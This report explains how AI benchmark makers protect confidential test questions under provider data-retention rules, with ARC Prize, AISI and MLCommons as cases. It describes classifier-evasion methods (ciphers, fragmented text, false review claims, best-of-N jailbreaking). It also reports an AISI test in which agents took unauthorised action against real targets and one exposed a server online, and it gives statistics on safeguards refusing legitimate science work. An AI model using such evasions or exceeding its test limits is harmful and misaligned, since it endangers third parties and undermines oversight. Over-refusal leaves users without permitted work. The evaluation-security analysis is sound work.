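Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It shares its underlying system with Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, but it has additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The 30-day storage rule covered both models and any later ones of similar ability. Businesses with existing zero-retention contracts had to turn on storage to use the new model. Many declined, and Microsoft restricted its staff's use of it.

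ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider it tests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators withheld their proprietary prompts. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, two companies that compare models, published scores, but these were hard to interpret because the model refused biology and cybersecurity questions.

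Anthropic argues for storing requests because some attacks can't be detected from any single one. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A filter that checks each version separately and then discards it may never detect the campaign. Spies and extortionists can spread their work over many sessions and accounts, and some use credentials stolen from legitimate businesses. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A company can connect such events only if it keeps records of them for a while.

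Anthropic also limited its use of that record through its promises on training, deletion and staff access. In an August risk report, it acknowledged that customers would dislike the rule and that the rule could hurt the company if rivals did not follow. The promises and the business risk make it less likely that Anthropic was using safety as an excuse to collect data.

Even an exemption for evaluators would carry some risk. A benchmark run can look like an attack because it sends many similar prompts from one account, sometimes on alarming subjects. Someone who stole a well-known evaluator's API key would get the exemption too. This argument follows from what Anthropic said about stolen credentials, though the company did not apply it to evaluators specifically.

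ARC Prize had good reasons to refuse even if it trusted Anthropic completely. Its puzzles measure whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen, and a model that has trained on a puzzle no longer has to work out the rule. Lukas Donkers, answering for the project in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, made the same point about the secret games in the project's newest benchmark, saying that AI labs could simply train on them if they leaked.

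Good replacement puzzles take work to produce. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each task for ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, and that at least two people solved each task in the final set. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts that the puzzles it sends to companies' servers may leak to a limited extent. Its main defences are zero-retention agreements and a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. Anthropic's terms would have removed the zero-retention protection for a set of puzzles that the foundation also uses to rank every other company's models. They would also have given Anthropic an exception that its competitors did not have and could reasonably have requested too.

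Anthropic's promise not to train on the test questions covered only what the company intended to do. ARC Prize also had to consider the risks of accidents, break-ins, legal holds and longer storage of flagged material.

Each side described a real risk. Anthropic showed why it needed to monitor its customers in general, but not why it needed to keep ARC Prize's harmless puzzles for 30 days. It could probably have given the foundation a separate account limited to one day and a fixed number of requests, which would have been of little use to a thief. ARC Prize could not say how much danger the 30 days added. The puzzles would have reached Anthropic's servers under either arrangement, and even with zero retention ARC Prize would have had to trust the company to delete them. The added risk from a single run was probably small. Still, a nonprofit that tests competing companies has good reason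 to apply one rule to all of them, because otherwise it must decide in public which companies it trusts.

The foundation's refusal did not extend to Anthropic's other models. On July 24, the foundation published results for Claude Opus 5, which the storage rule did not cover. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model scored 90.4% on the unpublished ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

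### Letting the customer hold the stored copy

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded to customers' objections by separating the monitoring of prompts from the question of who stores them. On August 19, 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, after working on it with more than 100 customers.

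When an evaluator sends Claude a question under Anthropic's arrangement, the system stores the question and answer in an account that the evaluator rents from a cloud company. The evaluator can encrypt them with its own key, decide who has access and log every use. Automated monitoring checks recent traffic in the account for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop a biological weapon or signs of a stolen credential. If it finds one, it creates a report, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, that the evaluator's own staff can investigate. Pogorelec reports that these cases contain no prompts or responses, that employees of Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the conversations, and that the conversations are not used to train models or classifiers.

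OpenAI's design is similar, with one more option. Zero-retention customers keep the content on infrastructure they control, but OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with a key that only the customer has. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to show OpenAI the relevant prompts, but an evaluator who does so reveals the questions it was protecting.

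In both systems, software has to read the prompts. Encrypted questions look random to anyone without the key, so two rewordings of the same dangerous request no longer resemble each other. The monitoring program can compare them only if the customer lets it use the key to decrypt them. A customer who holds the key can therefore protect the stored questions from employees and from thieves who copy the files, but still has to trust the monitoring program and whoever wrote it.

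The companies gave little evidence to support that trust when they announced the systems. The DeepLearning.AI article on retention policies noted that neither company had explained how its software would read data that its staff could not see, or published an independent audit. Neither had disclosed its exact criteria for calling something unsafe. OpenAI planned to publish a technical paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* observed that until the paper was published, nobody outside the company could check the claim that the system traces patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the prompts.

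An evaluator still benefits from holding the stored copy. It already has the questions, so a second copy in its own account adds only a modest security risk, and it should be able to see in its access log when the monitoring software opened the files. But the log covers only the evaluator's storage account, so the evaluator cannot use it to check whether the model's servers kept another copy when answering. Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data has reached the customer's storage, and the evaluator has to trust Anthropic on this.

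When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a deployment that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and all the data stays in its environment. Google also develops Gemini, one of Claude's main competitors, so an evaluator who tests Claude through Google could expose its questions to a second developer whose models it may want to test next. Going directly to Anthropic avoids that, but Anthropic then runs the monitoring.

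It is also unclear how a legal hold would work when the customer has the only copy of the logs. Neither company had said whether a court could order those logs to be handed over in a lawsuit against the AI company.

*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's system was then in public beta, and support for Microsoft's platform was still to come. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so an evaluator has to turn on all three for full protection. Anthropic doesn't charge for these options, but the cloud company charges for storage and data transfer.

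Small evaluators may have trouble getting access. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns applicants that completing its form does not guarantee a place. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June storage rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers. Anthropic designed the system with the regulators of banks, insurers and hospitals in mind, and names no AI testing organisation among the customers it consulted. A university group with an unpublished test may need the same protection as a bank but have much less influence over Anthropic.

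### How ARC Prize came to test the Fable models

ARC Prize did eventually publish scores for Fable 5. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these figures for the three Fable models:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | No score |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.5% | 90.0% | No score |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

The Fable 5 entry is dated June 9, the day Anthropic released the model, but the ARC Prize Foundation was refusing to test it then, so the test must have happened later. Because the foundation reports leading scores only on unpublished puzzles, Anthropic's servers presumably did receive some of them.

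The results list does not include the terms. They were most likely those of an interim arrangement that Anthropic introduced in September, which let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary zero data retention until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready. Anthropic later extended the arrangement to Fable 5.2. It would have satisfied ARC Prize's rule, but so would a private agreement between ARC Prize and Anthropic.

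ARC Prize also had some results for these models that are not in the list. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites ARC Prize for a score of around 20% by "Fable-class" models on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize could have obtained that figure from the benchmark's public games, which it could send to Anthropic under any terms. The article does not specify which games were used, so the figure is not evidence that ARC Prize had relaxed its rule.

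Anthropic offers the interim arrangement to eligible customers for "their own internal business applications", so it may not cover a benchmark whose results the evaluator will publish. Anthropic can also change or withdraw it. Before relying on the arrangement, other evaluators should get written confirmation that their test qualifies, and they should finish the test while that confirmation still applies.

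### The terms at the end of 2026

The table lists the terms that apply to an evaluator using a paid API. The OpenAI row reflects the company's August 2026 announcement, and the Fable models row reflects Anthropic's terms in late November.

| Provider and models | Default storage | Zero data retention | Training on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions | For eligible API customers, except for images flagged as possible child abuse | Only if the customer opts in |
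| Anthropic: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | At least 30 days | For eligible customers, through the interim arrangement; Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is the planned replacement | Only with express permission |
| Anthropic: models outside the June rule | Up to 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions | For eligible customers | Only with express permission |
| Google: Gemini API | 55 days | Apparently available to some evaluators | Not on the paid tier |

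The entry on zero retention at Google is an inference. ARC Prize requires zero retention from every provider and published scores for several Gemini 4 models in October and November 2026, so Google presumably agreed to it for those tests. Google may not offer the same terms to a less prominent evaluator.

### What to settle before the first prompt

ARC Prize uses other safeguards along with a zero-retention setting. It signs confidentiality agreements where it can and works with providers to prevent their systems from keeping the puzzles by accident. It leaves web search off during tests so that no part of a puzzle reaches the open web. When outsiders submit programs for verification, ARC Prize checks the code for logging and for calls to unknown services.

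An evaluator's agreement should name the exact model, platform and workspace. A general zero-retention contract may not be enough, because Anthropic overrode existing ones when it released Fable 5 and can add more models to its list. The evaluator should ask for notice before the terms change and for the right to stop a test already under way. The agreement should also state what happens to a prompt that the safety systems flag, including who may read it and whether the developer will delete it once a reviewer recognises it as part of a test.

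Before sending any private questions, the evaluator can run a batch of public ones through the same account. This will reveal a wrong workspace setting or an unexpected refusal. The evaluator should then publish the retention terms and the date of the test next to the score. ARC Prize's general policy states what it requires of every provider, but a note beside the Fable 5 score would have explained how the foundation came to test a model it had first turned down.

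## Arranging access for dangerous-capability tests

Data storage was the only thing that prevented ARC Prize from testing Claude Fable 5 on its puzzles, because the puzzles are harmless. When a test asks whether a model could help make a nerve agent or break into a power company's network, the developer's safety classifiers may also flag the prompts for review, block them, or pass them to a weaker model, even with zero data retention.

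To find out what the model itself can do, the evaluator has to ask the developer to switch the classifiers off. The developer will want to know who is asking and what the test is about, so the evaluator gives up some secrecy before sending any questions.

### Refusals and fallbacks in the scores

When Fable 5 was released, Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI model engineering. A flagged prompt never reached Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. An evaluator using the API got a refusal, and could either score it as a failure or have the older Claude Opus 4.8 try the question. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event but didn't mark the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with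 Opus 4.8's work.

Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to the same article. Vals AI's own release note, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), mentions only "a high rate of refusals". On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Vals AI accepted Opus 4.8's answers to the refused questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

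The difference of about 38 points consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Fable 5 answered at most about 62% of the questions itself. It got 55.56% of the whole set right, which is at least 89% of those it answered, so the lower score mostly reflects refusals triggered by the classifiers.

Refusals were still frequent when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, SRE Bench, fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Vals AI published a score with that help and a score without it, and its percentages are enough to work out a third:

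| Treatment of a task that needed a fallback model | Fable 5.1's score on SRE Bench | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the fallback model's work | 22.9% (60 of 262) | What a customer gets with fallback switched on |
| Count the task as a failure | 10.7% (28 of 262) | What a customer gets from Fable 5.1 alone, with its safeguards |
| Leave the task out | 41.8% (28 of 67) | What Fable 5.1 can do on the tasks its safeguards allow |

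The 67 remaining tasks may be easier than the others, so the 41.8% is useful only when compared with other models' scores on the same tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer-based jobs, reports such a comparison for Fable 5, which refused about 35% of the test's tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 on the same tasks.

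None of these scores shows what Fable 5 could do for someone who got past the classifiers, which is what a dangerous-capability test should measure. That requires testing a version without classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that such a score would describe a model the public can't reach, and that a score with the classifiers on goes out of date whenever Anthropic retunes them. Both points are fair, and a customer choosing a model should care more about the version on sale. But a government worried about poisoners also needs the score without classifiers, because some attackers will get past the safeguards.

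Anthropic knows that its biology safeguards block legitimate work. Its paper *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends the trade-off on the ground that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. For an evaluator with a private test, though, a blocked question is about the worst outcome. The developer has received the question and may store it for longer because it was flagged, while the evaluator has learned nothing about the model.

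A refusal partway through a task can expose test data as well as the question. LatchBio, a company that makes biology benchmarks, reports in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In those runs, the model had executed a median of four commands before refusing, and in 40% of them it had opened a biological data file, which sent some of the data to the developer.

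### What the request gives away

An evaluator can ask for early access to a model, an account with certain classifiers turned off, or a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Early access alone may not be enough. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch, Opus 4.8 still replaced it on roughly 8% of tasks.

An evaluator that asks for any of these can no longer stay anonymous. It must also reveal at least the broad subject of the test, since a developer that agrees to disable its cybersecurity classifiers knows that a cybersecurity test is coming. Evaluators may soon have to reveal more. In August 2026, after two outside tests of its models went wrong, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of such tests and assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access. The review also covers isolation, monitoring and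 the conditions for stopping a test. These are sensible things to ask about, but answering all of them carefully would come close to describing the test.

The version without safeguards also differs by design from the one the developer sells, and the evaluator has to trust that the developer changed nothing else.

### The terms that governments have obtained

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have the deepest access of any outside evaluators whose arrangements are public. The US centre, which is part of the federal standards agency NIST, has since been renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary.

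Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in the most detail what a developer gives testers. Both institutes received models with protections ranging from none to full safeguards, as well as helpful-only versions for measuring capability. They could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, which let them refine an attack step by step. Anthropic also gave them its safeguard designs, known weaknesses and lists of specific prohibited requests. At critical times, the teams were in contact daily.

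Other developers have similar arrangements. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards. In the UK, Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, announced a memorandum under which Google DeepMind shares models, data and ideas with AISI and publishes joint reports.

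These announcements describe in some detail what the developers give the institutes, but not whether a developer may log the institutes' prompts, how long it may keep them, or who owns the tests. Although the underlying agreements may well settle all three, a reader of an AISI or CAISI result can't assume that the developer never kept the questions.

The US agreements allow testing in classified environments, and if the model runs inside one, the prompts could stay out of the developer's ordinary logs. NIST has not described the set-up. The same agreements support "information-sharing, driving voluntary product improvements", so the developers evidently expect to learn something from the tests. But in March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the privacy-software group that also worked on the secure-enclave proposal. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes the agreement's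 purpose as measuring AI systems when the data, the model or the benchmark must remain confidential. This suggests that CAISI does not consider its present methods sufficient for every test.

Neither institute is well placed to insist on strict terms. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. ARC Prize refused a test over a logging clause, but an institute that can lose its access so easily will probably hesitate to do the same.

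Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported in June 2026 that CAISI's ability to publish its findings was in doubt. CAISI has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, but it didn't need the developer's cooperation because the model is open-weight.

Private evaluators work under contracts that outsiders rarely see. Isaac and Larter name Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Google DeepMind's models without describing the contract terms, and OpenAI uses the security company Irregular. Testers of the most restricted American models may need government approval as well as the developer's consent. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the government must now approve the companies' lists of partners, although a White House official called participation voluntary.

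### The UK institute's security changes

A test run with safeguards off can also leak from the evaluator's side. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. The AI agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but in 10 of the runs they took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI detected unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour.

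In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a public tunnelling service to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server contained attack code for a known flaw in software on the test network. OpenAI said there was no evidence that any real system had contacted it. AISI presented the incident as a safety failure, but it also meant that, for a time, anyone who found the server could have seen part of a solution to an unpublished test.

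According to OpenAI's account, it learned of the incident from AISI on August 3, six days after AISI's staff noticed it. This is a small sign that OpenAI was not watching the test traffic closely, though it may still have been storing it.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, it reported that it had made all three, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre:

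- tighter controls on internet access
- monitoring of evaluations in real time, as they run
- a reassessment of how it designs the tests and the environments in which they run

It could then resume most of its testing, and described the work so far as a first phase.

Restricting internet access prevents an agent from publishing parts of a test online, but it makes the test less realistic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, written after the company's tests reached real websites by mistake, argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet.

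The design of the test environment affects what the developer can learn. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent confined to the institute's research platform identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. If a closed model drives such an agent, everything the agent finds is sent to the developer's servers. An evaluator should therefore remove names, old results and other tests from any machine the agent can search.

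Real-time monitoring may also help evaluators negotiate. A developer that lends out a model without safeguards has good reason to want someone watching it. If the evaluator can show that its own staff are watching the model, it has a better case for asking the developer not to monitor it.

### Sharing hazardous questions or holding some back

When a test finds something dangerous, the evaluator has to decide how much to tell the developer. A developer that has the questions can run them on every new version of its model, including versions that outsiders never see, and fix the problems they reveal. An evaluator that visits a few times a year can't test every version.

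Anthropic's work with the two institutes shows how sharing can help a developer repair its safeguards. Government testers got past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the content. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers and split dangerous text into fragments that looked innocent separately. They built a "universal jailbreak", a method that works for many different harmful requests, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards because patching that one method would have left related ones open. Anthropic could not have made these repairs from a score alone. This is the company's own account, but the repairs are specific enough to be believable.

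Once an evaluator shares questions with a developer, they no longer provide an independent check on whether the developer's repair works. Suppose an evaluator writes 400 requests for help with toxins and divides them at random into two halves, keeping near-duplicates together. The model gives useful help on 60% of each half. The evaluator shares one half with the developer and reruns both halves after the repair. If useful help falls to 5% on the shared half but only to 40% on the other, the developer has mostly taught the model to refuse the particular requests it was shown. With 200 questions in each half, chance would not produce a gap that large. If both halves fall to about 5%, the repair probably works on requests of this kind in general. An evaluator that had shared all 400 would see about 5% in either case, so it could not tell which had happened.

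The second half works only once if the evaluator has to send it through the developer's servers. There are fewer examples of evaluators deliberately withholding hazardous questions than of evaluators sharing them. The closest example is the enclave trial, in which Singapore's AI safety institute kept its prompts from the developer.

The case for sharing test material with a developer depends on the material. A jailbreak that works on a public model is a danger until someone fixes it, so the evaluator should report the method promptly and in full, much as security researchers privately report software flaws. The case is weaker for questions that measure knowledge, because the developer can hire chemists to write its own and the evaluator needs a long time to replace good ones.

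Deciding how much to share with the developer is easier when the evaluator has access to a helpful-only model, a version that doesn't refuse requests. Training the public model to refuse the shared questions should have little effect on the helpful-only version, so the evaluator can keep using those questions to measure what the model knows. The evaluator still needs unseen questions to find out whether the public model also refuses questions it wasn't trained on. Most evaluators should probably share every method that got past the refusals and a random part of the question set, and withhold the rest until there is a fix to test.

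### What the rules require

Current rules deal mainly with getting evaluators and auditors in, and with protecting the developer's secrets once they are there.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, goes furthest on access. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the code's central commitment, that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will test signatories' models in addition to the companies' own staff. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes two exceptions. A developer need not use outside evaluators if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

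Evaluators must receive adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Access to those versions addresses the problem with Fable 5's classifiers. In return, evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. These protocols bind the evaluator, not the developer, so an evaluator that wants the same protection for its questions should write it into its own contract.

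Illinois SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines whether the company has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. An auditor could do this without testing the model.

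The Act has useful rules on independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, limit copying and note-taking, and require confidentiality. These limits make sense for an auditor reading a company's documents, but an evaluator with a secret test needs limits on what the company may copy from the test.

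The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also relies on auditors. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Hiring an auditor doesn't commit a company to giving outside evaluators a model without safeguards, or to keeping the evaluators' questions private.

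Evaluators can't check for themselves whether a developer deleted their prompts on the promised date and kept them out of its training data, but an auditor with access to the developer's internal records could. An evaluator negotiating access in 2027 could ask the developer to add that check to its auditor's work and let the evaluator see the result.

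## Limiting how much each test run gives away

An auditor can check that a developer deleted a test's prompts only after the developer has received them. The evaluator can reduce the risk beforehand by sending fewer questions, sending them less often, and leaving out any information the model doesn't need to answer them.

### Sorting questions by who may see them

The ARC Prize Foundation divides its puzzles into tiers by who may receive them. The table combines figures from the foundation's web page on the benchmark's second version, *ARC-AGI-2*, and its paper on the third, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The third version replaced the puzzles with short games.

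| Tier | Who receives the questions | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | 1,120 puzzles | 25 games |
| Semi-private | Developers whose models the foundation tests through an API | 120 puzzles | 55 games |
| Private | A few trusted partners | 120 puzzles | 55 games |

Researchers can learn the format from the public tier. The foundation uses the semi-private tier to rank commercial models and the private tier to decide its annual competition. If a developer's logs leak, the foundation can no longer rely on the semi-private questions, but it can still run the competition.

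The foundation also limits how many companies receive the semi-private tier. It normally tests a commercial API only if the company earns more than $10 million a month, and it cites limiting exposure as one reason for not testing every model. It reports a single run instead of an average of several, and caps the cost of each run at $10,000. But it often tests a new model at several reasoning levels, so the model can receive the same puzzles three or four times.

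The game format adds some protection because a model has to finish each level before it sees the next. The foundation stops a model that takes more than five times the human baseline number of actions on a level, so a model that gets stuck early never receives the later levels. In March 2026, when no leading model scored above 0.5%, much of the material probably never reached the developers. That protection has mostly disappeared now that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%.

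### What to leave out of the request

An evaluator can easily withhold the reference answers to an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, where the model returns a grid of coloured squares and the evaluator's own script checks it against the correct one. Withholding them is harder when the answer is an essay, a proof or a reply to a dangerous request. According to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a language model often scores the answers in automated tests.

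If the grading model belongs to another AI company, that company may learn more about the test than the companies whose models are being tested. Suppose an evaluator tests models from eight companies and uses a ninth company's model to grade the answers. Each of the eight companies receives the questions once, without the reference answers, while the ninth receives every question eight times, along with the reference answer and all eight models' attempts. When the evaluator later tests the ninth company's own model, that company may already have had the complete test for months.

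An evaluator can keep test questions from a grader's developer by running an open-weight grader on its own hardware. For short answers, it can also send a commercial grader only the model's answer and the reference answer, and ask whether they mean the same thing. The grader's developer then sees those reference answers but not the questions. Using the tested company's own model as the grader avoids exposing the questions to a second developer, but it gives the tested company the answers and risks favouritism.

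The safety benchmark AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses several graders partly to avoid such favouritism. Some are open models trained for the job, and others are general-purpose language models with special instructions (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). The candidates named in the paper, such as LlamaGuard and Mistral Nemo, are open-weight, so MLCommons could run them itself. But it keeps the final selection secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any grader runs on another developer's servers.

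MLCommons has good reason to keep the graders secret. AILuminate has no list of correct answers, so the graders serve as its answer key. A developer that had them could block every reply from its model that they would mark as unsafe, and get a perfect score without making the model any safer by other standards.

Web search should stay off too, as it does in the ARC Prize Foundation's tests. The foundation also withholds other tools, such as code execution, by default. But *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model may use its own tools behind the API, where the evaluator can't see them. Evaluators concerned about this should ask the developer to confirm in writing that search is off on its side.

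### How many runs a question bank can support

An evaluator can treat its unpublished questions as a limited supply and calculate how many test runs they will last. If it has N questions, uses m of them in each run, and retires each question after r uses, they will last for N × r ÷ m runs. With 1,200 questions and 300 per run, that is 4 runs if each question is used once and 20 if each is used five times.

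Using fewer questions per run makes the bank last longer but the scores less precise. The standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from the choice of questions, is √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the model's accuracy. For a bank of 1,200 questions and a model that gets half of them right, the trade looks like this:

| Questions per run | Standard error | Runs with one use per question | Runs with five uses per question |
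|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5.8 points | 16 | 80 |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 4 | 20 |
| 1,200 | 1.4 points | 1 | 5 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, so the question bank lasts a quarter as long. The right number of questions depends on what the score is for. Seventy-five questions are enough to show that a model has gone from 20% to 60%, but too few to rank two models that are 5 points apart. Even with 300 questions each, two models tested on different questions need to be about 8 points apart before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

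Giving both models the same 300 questions helps, because neither can get an easier set. If they disagree on a fifth of the questions, a gap of about 5 points is enough to tell them apart. A finished model can't learn from prompts it receives during the test, but its developer could use them to train later models. An evaluator could therefore test every leading model on the same 300 questions within a few days and then retire the questions. The bank of 1,200 would last for four such rounds, with any number of models in each. But companies release models at different times, so some would have to wait for the next round.

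How many times a question may be used is a judgement based on the developer's terms and the question's subject. Five uses may be reasonable for a harmless puzzle under zero data retention, but one is safer for a question about nerve agents, which a classifier may flag and the developer may keep for two years. Second attempts after a connection error, runs at another reasoning level, and calls to a commercial grader also count as uses.

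The ARC Prize Foundation tests each model on all of the same 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and relies on releasing a new version of the test about once a year to make up for the exposure. That pace is recent, as ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, ARC-AGI-2 from March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 from March 2026. Even with the whole set, the scores are not very precise, because a score of 90% on 120 puzzles has a standard error of 2.7 points. The rise from 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 to 90.0% for Fable 5.1 amounts to about one puzzle.

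### Replacing used questions

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark tests whether chatbots give harmful replies in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Of the 24,000 prompts MLCommons reports, 12,000 are for practice. A tenth of these are public, and the rest are available on request. The other 12,000 make up the official test. MLCommons keeps them confidential and administers the test itself, so developers can't run it whenever they like. MLCommons also replaces questions gradually.

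MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. Rotation limits how long a leaked prompt can distort the scores, and it lets MLCommons compare results on new and old prompts. A large bank of prompts makes rotation easier. The official set has 1,000 prompts per category. If MLCommons sent a random quarter of them in each run, the standard error for a model that gave harmful replies to 10% would rise from about 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points in each category.

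In April 2026, MLCommons announced that it would base prompt rotation on measurements of each prompt, with the first parts of the system due that year. It plans to borrow from item response theory, a statistical method used in school and medical exams to estimate how hard each question is and how well it distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones. MLCommons will replace prompts that no longer distinguish between models and check that no category has too few prompts left.

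A prompt may stop being useful because it leaked or because all the models have become safer, and the measurements won't necessarily show which. Replacing it is right either way. But if it leaked, some published scores will already be wrong before the measurements reveal a problem. Limiting the number of times each prompt is used would retire some prompts before that happened, but it would also discard some good ones.

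New prompts also need authors, and each author could leak them. MLCommons bought the original prompts from three main suppliers and barred them from licensing the same material to anyone else. It now also wants prompts written by volunteers from member organisations and by members of the public who pass a qualification process. This should make the prompts more varied, but many more people will see part of the test, including some who work for developers.

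The people who write test questions may also use AI. MLCommons describes the 24,000 prompts as human-authored, yet Ghosh and colleagues write that suppliers had to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part of a prompt. A supplier that drafts prompts with a commercial model sends that model's developer something close to the finished question before the test starts. An evaluator can ban this in the contract, or at least find out which model the supplier used and be more cautious about that developer's scores.

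MLCommons supports its claim that AILuminate will last by citing its longevity score of 75 out of 100. The median for the 26 benchmarks compared was 5. The scores come from BenchRisk, a checklist of 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people and 196 ways to reduce the risk. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) awards points for each precaution. For example, it rates the severity of unlimited testing by developers at 0.8 and estimates that refusing to test on demand makes the problem 70% less likely. AILuminate therefore earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points for this precaution. The paper then converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100. The private version of ARC-AGI had the second-highest longevity score, 52.

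MLCommons reports this comparison itself and calls BenchRisk "independent", which is too generous. BenchRisk grew out of problems found while building AILuminate's predecessor, and several people worked on both projects. McGregor and colleagues disclose the overlap and warn that their method probably favours the benchmarks they scored first, and AILuminate was the second they scored. The points are expert estimates, and the team relies on what benchmark makers say about their own practices.

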